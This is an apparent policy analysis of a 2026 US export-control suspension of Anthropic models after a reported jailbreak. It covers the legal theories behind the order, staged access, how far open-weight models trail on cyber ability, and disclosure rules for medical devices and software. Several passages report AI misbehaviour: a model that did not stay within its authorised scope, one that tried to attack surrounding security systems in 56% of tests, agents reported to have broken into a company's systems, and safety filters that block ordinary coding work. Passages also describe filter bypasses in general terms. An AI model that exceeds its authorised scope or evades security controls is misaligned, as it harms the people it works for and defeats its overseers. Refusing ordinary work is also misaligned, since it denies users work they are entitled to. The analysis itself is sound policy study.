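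Suspected Chinese access would explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. The jailbreak affected Fable 5's filters, but Mythos 5's approved users already had most of the capabilities that those filters block. The jailbreak was therefore no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them, though a suspected foreign intrusion might be. Suspected Chinese access would also explain why Lutnick cited a rule about foreign military intelligence. If it was the main reason for the order, the case is weaker evidence of how governments respond to jailbreaks than it seems.

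### How the models came back

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". He let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it too. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and kept the controls on Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

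Four days later, the department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick said in a post that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Under the June executive order, companies share models with the government voluntarily and don't need approval to release them. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on which other organisations could receive Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

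Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the technique described in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may lack the detail an attacker would need. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

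The new classifier is hard to justify under either account. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, the classifier makes ordinary programming harder and prevents almost no harm. If the government is right that the flaw was serious, blocking one known technique leaves attackers free to look for others. The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, and nobody has published a figure for variations on it.

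CAISI's reported opinion of the old safeguards also weakens the government's case, because those safeguards were in place when Lutnick imposed the controls. But the opinion comes from Anthropic's paraphrase, and safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a serious flaw.

### Anthropic's promises

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the US government. It would give designated agencies early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards as well as the models. It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify officials and share the new defences for independent testing. It would provide staff and computing power for joint research. It would also help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

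Anthropic's promise to notify US officials about significant jailbreaks fills part of the gap in the law described earlier, because it applies even when a jailbreak has harmed nobody. However, Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are "significant", has set no deadline for notifying officials, and faces no stated penalty for failing to notify them. The promise covers only the US government, so the European AI Office and the British government would have to ask for the information separately.

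Anthropic made a firmer promise about the most serious cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It would begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirmed the severity. It was also creating a team to monitor its main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. These measures would help even without a regulator, since a report sent on a Friday night can otherwise wait until Monday.

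Some of the commitments continued work that predated the order, including nearly two years of cooperation on testing before release. Anthropic also called for strong regulation applied equally to all developers of the most capable models. It had an obvious interest in this because it had just accepted obligations that its competitors had not.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, giving a French engineer in Seattle the design of a controlled chip counts as exporting the design to France.

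BIS usually changes its controls by publishing a rule. It can act faster by privately notifying a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately. Rozenshtein notes that BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that these letters normally concern particular customers and often precede public rules, and that the breadth of the Anthropic order is unprecedented.

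Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The first provision fits the order badly because Lutnick restricted foreign persons from every country. Legion LegalTech, the American customer that sued, has employees in Canada, which is not one of the countries BIS is concerned about.

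The harder legal problem is what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein identifies three possibilities.

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it up | Anthropic's foreign employees | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive them | Lutnick restricted the whole model and named no controlled item that the outputs would help to make or use |
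| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its controls |

The Commerce Department had its strongest legal argument for controlling the weights, since they are the technology itself. But an order covering only the weights would have achieved the least, because it would have left Fable 5 available to customers worldwide and might have denied access to some of the researchers who could fix the model.

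To apply export controls to customers, the department has to treat sending a prompt and receiving an answer as an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes propose a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

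Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". A deemed export requires a release of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. If providing answers isn't a release, the department had no authority to cut off foreign customers inside the United States.

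The department's best reply is probably that a model's answers leak the technology a little at a time. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on its answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary programs. The export rules exclude the code that a computer runs from deemed exports, even though people can use it to reconstruct something like the source code. The analogy is weaker if distillation is much easier than reverse engineering, as the number of complaints about distillation suggests. But distillation can copy any model that foreigners use, without a jailbreak, so an order based on it would logically apply to OpenAI and Google too.

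The essay also suggests that Anthropic could use an exemption for widely disseminated software. A lawyer can argue in the alternative, but it's difficult to maintain both the main argument, that customers never receive the model, and the claim that Anthropic has already distributed it widely.

The Harvard essay and Mayer Brown make a better case than the department did, at least for ordinary customers. No court had ruled on the department's theory when the controls ended. Legion LegalTech had asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026), but the department lifted the controls a week after the company sued. A judge may now find nothing left to decide, so the government could use the same theory again.

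### Whether the restriction was justified

It is sensible to investigate when experts report a bypass. Amazon's researchers had relevant skills, and officials would have been negligent to ignore their report. It was also better for officials to act on a test than to wait for an attack, which is when most of the reporting laws apply.

There is little evidence for going further, or at least little that is public. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he referred to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not describe any results. Anthropic had complained on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential jailbreak. Nearly all the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an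 incentive to choose comparisons that favoured it. Still, its claims about the other models are specific, and anyone with Amazon's prompts could check them.

The case for a suspension was weak under the rule proposed earlier, which weighs added harm against lost benefits, if Anthropic's comparison with other models was right. The lost benefits were large. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and a British MP said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access to it for two weeks, although nobody had reported a jailbreak of that version.

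The government's strongest defence is that it had to act before it knew how serious the flaw was. That could justify a short suspension, but Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks. Anthropic says that by the evening of 12 June it had already confirmed that GPT-5.5 could match the results in the report, so CAISI could probably have repeated the comparison within a few days. If CAISI's comparison had revealed something worse, officials could have said so and extended the suspension.

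The government could also have chosen a milder restriction. Anthropic already sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and the government could have asked it to send all requests to find or fix software flaws there until the new classifier was ready. Many programmers would have had to use a weaker model for part of their work, but everyone else could have continued as before. An attacker might, however, have disguised such a request as ordinary programming. Sacks would answer that the government did offer Amodei a milder option, fixing the flaw. But the controls lasted 18 days while the company built and tested its solution, so meeting a demand to fix the flaw within hours would in practice have meant withdrawing the model.

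### Process and the conditions for return

Kessler told the committee that no other department had reviewed the order and that "is informed" letters did not require such a review. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary export licence applications. Having fewer reviewers speeds up a decision, which matters in an emergency, but the government could have held the wider review during the following week.

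In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members asked Lutnick whether, before acting, the department had tested other models against the same standard and given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in the statute's section on emerging technologies. Kessler's reported answer, that "is informed" letters need no such review, doesn't settle the second question, because Lutnick had also relied on the emerging technologies section.

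The members also asked which criteria would lead the department to lift the controls and who would decide. In his first letter, Lutnick said only that the controls would last "until further notice" and explained how to apply for a licence. Sacks gave an informal condition in a social media post, that Anthropic patch the jailbreak. This was at least achievable, unlike a requirement to prove that no jailbreak existed. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, warns that a standard of perfect control may be incompatible with having useful models at all. But Sacks never said how reliably the patch had to work or who would test it, so neither Anthropic nor the next provider could know in advance whether a patch that worked 99% of the time would be enough.

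The lack of published reasons also made the suspicion of retaliation harder to dismiss. In February, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new export controls. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

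Her ruling concerned a different department and a different law, so it can't show why Lutnick acted. Sacks denied any connection, and some facts support him. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, the controls ended within three weeks, and the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month. But OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after launch, backed by criminal penalties. Just Security suggested that Lutnick's department could end the speculation simply by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps needed to remove it and the likelihood that other models had the same problem.

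### Whether candour helped Anthropic

Three days before the order, Anthropic had told the public that its safeguards would sometimes fail. There is no sign that this admission led to the restriction. Officials acted after Amazon's warning, and the parts of Sacks's account that journalists quoted do not mention the launch statement. Because of the statement, Anthropic could point out that it had predicted narrow jailbreaks and planned for them, which kept its position consistent. If it had advertised unbreakable filters, it would have looked dishonest as well as vulnerable.

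But the admission didn't protect Anthropic either, because it was too general for officials to use in deciding how to respond to a jailbreak. If the company had written at launch that it would withdraw the model after a confirmed universal jailbreak, but would keep selling it while fixing a narrow one that gave attackers nothing new, officials might still have rejected that policy. But they would have had to explain why, and the argument could have taken place before hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

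Anthropic's candour about the model's abilities probably did the company more damage. It had spent months explaining how dangerous a Mythos-class model could be in the wrong hands. This information was useful and may well have been accurate, but it also gave officials a reason to treat any hole in Fable 5's filters as access to a cyber weapon. The official who spoke to Axios distinguished Fable 5 from its rivals on this basis. A provider that had said less about its model's hacking abilities might have faced less scrutiny.

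One case can't show how often this happens. Measuring the effect of disclosure would require comparing providers that disclosed their weaknesses with providers that had similar weaknesses and didn't disclose them, but Fable 5 is the only leading model that the US government has restricted in this way. Outsiders also can't tell from Lutnick's letter how much weight he gave to the jailbreak, the suspected Chinese access, Amodei's conduct on the phone or the earlier dispute with the Pentagon. If he gave the jailbreak little weight, providers have less reason to fear reporting one.

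Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government about their models. Kessler seems to expect the opposite. He told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release. The threat may persuade companies to hand over their models for testing, but it gives them no reason to disclose gaps that the testers miss.

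The case may also change how companies report flaws in each other's models. Jassy went to senior officials two days after the launch, and the model was suspended a day later. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, but a direct competitor would gain from such a suspension. Unless the government checks whether rival models have the same flaw before it acts, a company could get a competitor's product removed from the market by finding a narrow jailbreak and describing it as serious.

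## Staged access, open models and how long a restriction can hold

The US export controls on Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days. If they had lasted a year, they would have become less effective each month, because rival companies keep releasing stronger models, and anyone can download some of them. The value of a restriction depends on how soon attackers can get the same abilities elsewhere and on what defenders do before then.

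### Limits that companies set themselves

Companies also limit their own models without an order from anyone. The table compares three such decisions from 2026.

| Model | What the company withheld, and from whom | Stated reason | Who could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The whole model, from everyone except about 50 partners at first | Software companies needed time to prepare, and no safeguards were strong enough | The UK AI Security Institute tested its abilities; security firms examined some of the flaws it found |
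| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Its strongest cyber functions, from everyone except a small group of testers | It reached the "Critical" cyber level in OpenAI's own framework | Outside testers looked for jailbreaks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | The whole model, from the public | It didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | The reported tests were OpenAI's own |

When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April, it warned that hacking abilities like the model's would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely", in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* is a programme to secure important software before attackers get similar models, and its partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150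 more organisations, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. The new filters may well have been ready by then, but Anthropic did not need any outsider to agree that they were before releasing the model. Mythos 5 stayed restricted, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the later Mythos 5.1 was also available only to a small set of vetted organisations.

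Outsiders could check parts of Anthropic's case. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 open-source software flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that 91% were real but only 62% deserved the rating. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the company withheld the details and expected people to trust it. According to VulnCheck, a security vendor, a public ledger now shows Claude's severity ratings.

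OpenAI withheld less. Under its framework, a model is at the Critical level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first, then more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Everyone else would get Astra with stricter safeguards. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to security.

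The general release was also staged. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations received the model first and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days. OpenAI has a commercial reason to widen access to the restricted functions because, according to Fortune (2026), it regards sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue.

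OpenAI had a different reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Vetting customers does little to reduce this risk, because the model could cause harm while working for an honest user. Good results for one version also appear to be weak evidence about the next. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had described the first Astra as its most aligned model to date. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, while the first Astra never did.

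### Staged access compared with suspension

Staged access keeps some of the benefits that a suspension removes, but adds some risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that each month a new model with no limits on cyber use would let attackers do $80 million of added damage and bring honest users $30 million of benefits, including $10 million from security work.

| Option | Monthly benefit | Monthly added harm | Net |
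| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General release without cyber limits | $30m | $80m | −$50m |
| Whole model for vetted partners only | $7m | $4m, from stolen accounts and dishonest staff | +$3m |
| General release, with the strongest cyber functions for vetted users only | $25m | $15m, from attackers who get past the filters | +$10m |
| Full suspension | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Reserving the cyber functions works best here because the filters stop most attackers. If attackers who got past the filters did more than $22 million of damage, it would be better to restrict the whole model to vetted partners. Anthropic was in roughly that position in the spring, when it had no filters it trusted.

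Vetting can also fail. Albergotti's unnamed source said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Vetting leaves out most defenders, too. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will need the most advanced cyber tools, but its programme covered only about 200 organisations after the June expansion.

### Why nobody can recall an open model

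With an open-weight model, all these options disappear on release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filters and account bans only work if the developer controls access. Refusal training remains in the downloaded copy, but users can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers met little resistance from recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

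Open models also have benefits. A hospital could run one without sending patient data to anyone, and could rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. But this also means that no one can recall an attacker's copy. A government could order the publisher to stop offering the file, but that would not remove existing copies or stop other sites from redistributing them.

Any restriction on an open model therefore has to come before its release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. According to Anthropic, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks on average to patch. At that rate, a partner that used GLM-5.3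 to find a serious flaw on the first day would have had barely enough time to fix it before the weights were released.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. It measured ability with a single score that combined many benchmarks. The estimate is the average of the gaps for each day from 1 January to 28 May. Each day's gap is the time since the leading model was last not significantly better than the best open model available that day.

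The "not significantly better" test makes it easier for open models to count as having caught up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even that may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and the score leaves out any model with too few public results. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, though it describes its data as imperfect.

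The UK institute measured cyber abilities directly by testing models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. One simulation was a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as a model released almost seven months earlier.

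AISI's headline range of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open models. On the network attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in cyber, so it lagged by more than seven months. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders, and it made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance.

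| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models on 291 cyber tasks | About 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a combined cyber score | 6 to 7 months |

The Lyptus estimate comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, and the October estimate from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 are more favorable. The company reports that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark for finding known flaws, but a model can lead on one test and still be months behind on a broader measure.

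All these estimates average over past progress, and a sudden jump may take longer to copy. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. If Epoch AI counts back from GLM-5.3's release in August, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of January or February, before either jump.

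### What a delay can buy

Suppose an open model matches a restricted capability five months after launch, and a regulator imposes the restriction two months after launch. The restriction can then keep the capability from attackers for at most three months, even if it stays in force for years. In general,

time gained = the smaller of D and (L − t)

where D is the length of the restriction, L is the time from launch until attackers can get the same capability elsewhere, and t is the time from launch to the restriction. If t is larger than L, the restriction gains nothing. With AISI's range of four to seven months for L, a restriction imposed after two months gains between two and five. A six-week wait for documents, like the European Commission's in the autumn, would use up half of the three months in the example.

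L can be much shorter than the lag of open models, because another closed model may arrive first. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites sceptics who point out that the two models performed equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed. GPT-5.5 had filters, but the UK institute broke them within hours. Withholding Mythos Preview may have gained little more than two weeks for the abilities those benchmarks measure. L was zero for the bypass behind the Fable 5 order if Anthropic is right that weaker models could already do the same work.

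Even a short delay can give defenders valuable time to fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and programmers can fix 100 a month. During a three-month delay, they would fix 300, leaving 700 for attackers to find. Three times as many programmers would fix 900 in the same period. A government can pay for more programmers, but it has little influence over when a foreign laboratory releases its next model.

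The results of Project Glasswing suggest that fixing flaws is harder than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to open-source projects, which had fixed 75 of them. Across all severity levels, projects had fixed 97 of 1,596, according to a message on the security site Openwall (2026) that quotes Anthropic's public count. Anthropic says that most reports were recent and that it may have missed some fixes, but it also acknowledges that maintainers were overloaded and that some asked it to slow down.

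Organisations that own their code fixed flaws faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software. A delay therefore helps most where someone has the authority and staff to fix flaws.

Users also have to install the fixes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update late. But Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can study a fix before users receive it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A restriction therefore has to last long enough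 for developers to write a fix and get it to users.

A suspension that also cuts off defenders wastes much of this time. Mythos 5's approved users lost two weeks to such a suspension in June, while developers of open models could keep working. Staged access provides a similar delay and lets at least some defenders use that time.

### Attackers who switch to a less guarded model

Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, sees the progress of open models as a reason to stop arguing over access to one company's product. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that the restrictions kept a strong tool from defenders just as attackers gained one that nobody could monitor. He expects a black market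 in access to such models.

Good monitoring is a reason to leave a closed model on the market, particularly when attackers can easily switch to an open one. In a hypothetical example, 100 attackers could each do $1 million of damage with a closed model, but the provider's monitoring stops half of them, which leaves $50 million of damage. If the government suspends the model, 80 of them switch to an unmonitored open model that is 70% as effective, and the damage rises to $56 million. If only 60 switch, it falls to $42 million. Without the provider's monitoring, the closed model would have led to $100 million of damage, and suspending it would have reduced the damage in both cases.

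Attackers do lose some capability by switching to an open model. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 had lower cyber capabilities than Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model already on general sale. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that British and American government testers placed a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, above GLM-5.2 but well below the latest closed models. Uren's argument is therefore stronger for routine attacks, which an older model can handle, than for attacks that need the newest abilities. Price is no obstacle, since AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched.

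Defenders benefit from open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. It also quotes a critic who replies that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The US government's voluntary review of new models reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far, although review before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw.

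## Evidence from medical devices, software and driverless cars

Companies that make medical devices, software and driverless cars also sell products with flaws they haven't fixed, and they have been subject to disclosure rules for longer than AI providers have. Economists have measured the effects of disclosing software flaws and data breaches.

### Residual risk in medical devices

An insulin pump that connects to a hospital network can have software flaws, and an attacker who exploits one might injure a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, accepts that nobody can secure them completely. The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) classifies the risk from a known flaw as controlled if it is low enough to accept, and uncontrolled if it is unacceptable because existing precautions are inadequate.

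A manufacturer classifies a flaw by estimating how easily someone could exploit it and how badly a patient would be hurt, on a scale from temporary discomfort to death. The estimate of how easily it could be exploited is often guesswork. A manufacturer without data may assume a reasonable worst case, or even that an attack is certain, though the FDA suggests using a scoring system such as the CVSS instead. Even in borderline cases, the manufacturer should classify the risk as either controlled or uncontrolled. Theft of patient records doesn't count as harm in this assessment, though it may be serious under privacy law.

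The classification determines what the manufacturer must report. It can usually fix a controlled risk without a special report to the FDA, although makers of the highest-risk devices mention the change in their annual reports. Manufacturers must report uncontrolled risks, but the FDA does not intend to enforce that duty if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

1. It knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the flaw.
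2. Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it warns customers, identifies interim precautions and draws up a plan to reduce the risk.
3. Within 60 days, it distributes a tested fix that brings the risk down to an acceptable level.
4. It actively takes part in an industry group that shares information about such flaws, and gives the group its customer notices.

In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer discovers a flaw that affects how its device works. It has no patch ready, so within 30 days it tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks, which controls the risk temporarily. It distributes a patch within 60 days. Because it belongs to an information-sharing group, it doesn't have to report the flaw to the FDA. In another example, a stranger could reprogram an implanted device such as a pacemaker. The manufacturer distributes a patch within 60 days but has to report the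 flaw because it doesn't belong to such a group.

This is a narrow safe harbour of the kind proposed earlier. The manufacturer is excused from one report but must still report any deaths or serious injuries. If it doesn't address an uncontrolled risk, the FDA may treat the device as having a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, and take enforcement action. Companies can also request legal protection for information they share with the group. If the information qualifies, regulators and people who sue the company can't use it, which addresses the fear that written records will become evidence.

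The 2016 guidance is not binding, but it remains on the FDA's website, with a new preface about quality rules that took effect in February 2026. The law behind it has become stricter. 24x7's *FDA Finalizes Medical Device Cybersecurity Premarket Guidance* explains that a 2022 statute requires makers of certain connected devices to include cybersecurity information when they apply to sell them. This information must include a plan for handling flaws found after the sale, with procedures for coordinated disclosure, according to 24x7's *FDA Updates Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance*. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) records that the FDA revised its guidance on these applications again on 3 February 2026.

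The FDA's guidance shows that a reporting duty can start before anyone is hurt, though it can't show whether patients are safer as a result. In the earlier example, a researcher reports a universal jailbreak to an American provider in October 2026, with no known victim. Under the AI laws described above, the provider might not have to tell anyone. Under a copy of the FDA's rule, it would have to classify the risk. If the risk was uncontrolled, the provider would have to report it to the regulator unless it warned its business customers within 30 days and reduced the risk within 60. It would not have to report minor jailbreaks to the regulator.

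The FDA's classification is harder to apply to general-purpose AI models. The agency notes that a flaw in a thermometer's temperature reading may matter much less than one in an insulin pump's dosage. A manufacturer can make that comparison because each device has a defined use. The provider of a general-purpose model doesn't know how its next customer will use the model. A company that sells a CV-scoring tool could use the FDA's method almost unchanged, but the provider of the underlying model would need a separate classification for each kind of misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

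The FDA's 60-day limit could be adapted to language models even though nobody can fully repair one, because the FDA accepts a lasting precaution in place of a repair if it makes the remaining risk acceptable. An AI provider could meet a similar deadline by restricting a dangerous function to vetted users. But device manufacturers, like AI providers, decide for themselves which risks are acceptable, so a company can avoid the deadlines by calling a risk controlled.

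### Whether publicity speeds up patches

When the CERT Coordination Center (CERT) coordinates the disclosure of a software flaw, it normally publishes an advisory after 45 days, whether or not a patch is ready. The advisory links to any patch and gives users enough technical detail to protect themselves.

Some researchers prefer full disclosure, which means immediately posting everything about a software flaw to a public mailing list, occasionally with working attack code. They argue that publicity forces vendors to hurry, and their opponents reply that full disclosure leaves users defenceless. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a compromise, a protected period in which the vendor can prepare a patch.

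Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether disclosure makes vendors release patches faster, using records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For a vendor with a constant 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, an increase to 2.5% would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

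*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a re-analysis on the statistics blog Shape of Code, offers weaker evidence than it claims that public disclosure speeds up patching. It used data covering 2001 to 2003 that the original researchers had released. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws, possibly because people report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the blog concludes that patches take about 35% longer when disclosure is private, or 63% longer in a later model.

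But the blog's coefficients seem to point the other way. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means that the patch comes sooner, and the blog's average effect for private disclosure is positive. Unless the blog labelled the variable backwards, this suggests that private reports led to faster patches. The model also fits the data poorly (R² = 0.148, or 0.231 in the later version), so it is weak evidence for either side, and the peer-reviewed original study deserves more weight.

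Publicity would probably push AI providers to patch quickly too, since it threatens their reputation in the same way. But a fast patch is less useful when it covers only the reported attack. An AI version of coordinated disclosure should therefore let the researcher attack the fix before the publication date, and the advisory should report the result.

### Whether publicity attracts attacks

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots to study attackers. Honeypots are decoy computers that no honest user has any reason to contact. They recorded the traffic reaching 14 honeypots during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, then searched it for known signs of attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. At any time, each flaw was secret, public without a patch, or public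 with a patch.

The team estimated the effects in several ways. The simplest compared the change in attacks on one group of flaws with the change on another over the same period. Another used a regression to control for each flaw's characteristics and the general level of attacks at the time.

| What happens to the flaw | Change in attacks per computer per day, simple comparison | Same, regression |
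| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone publishes it without a patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| The vendor patches it after publication | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| The vendor patches a secret flaw, which also makes it public | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Both methods suggest that publication attracts attacks, but their results differ on whether a later patch reduces them. When the team also accounted for the time since each event, the results again showed that patching a public flaw reduced attacks. Patches can help attackers as well as users, as with the Firefox fixes described earlier. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch was available and 40 days after when one wasn't.

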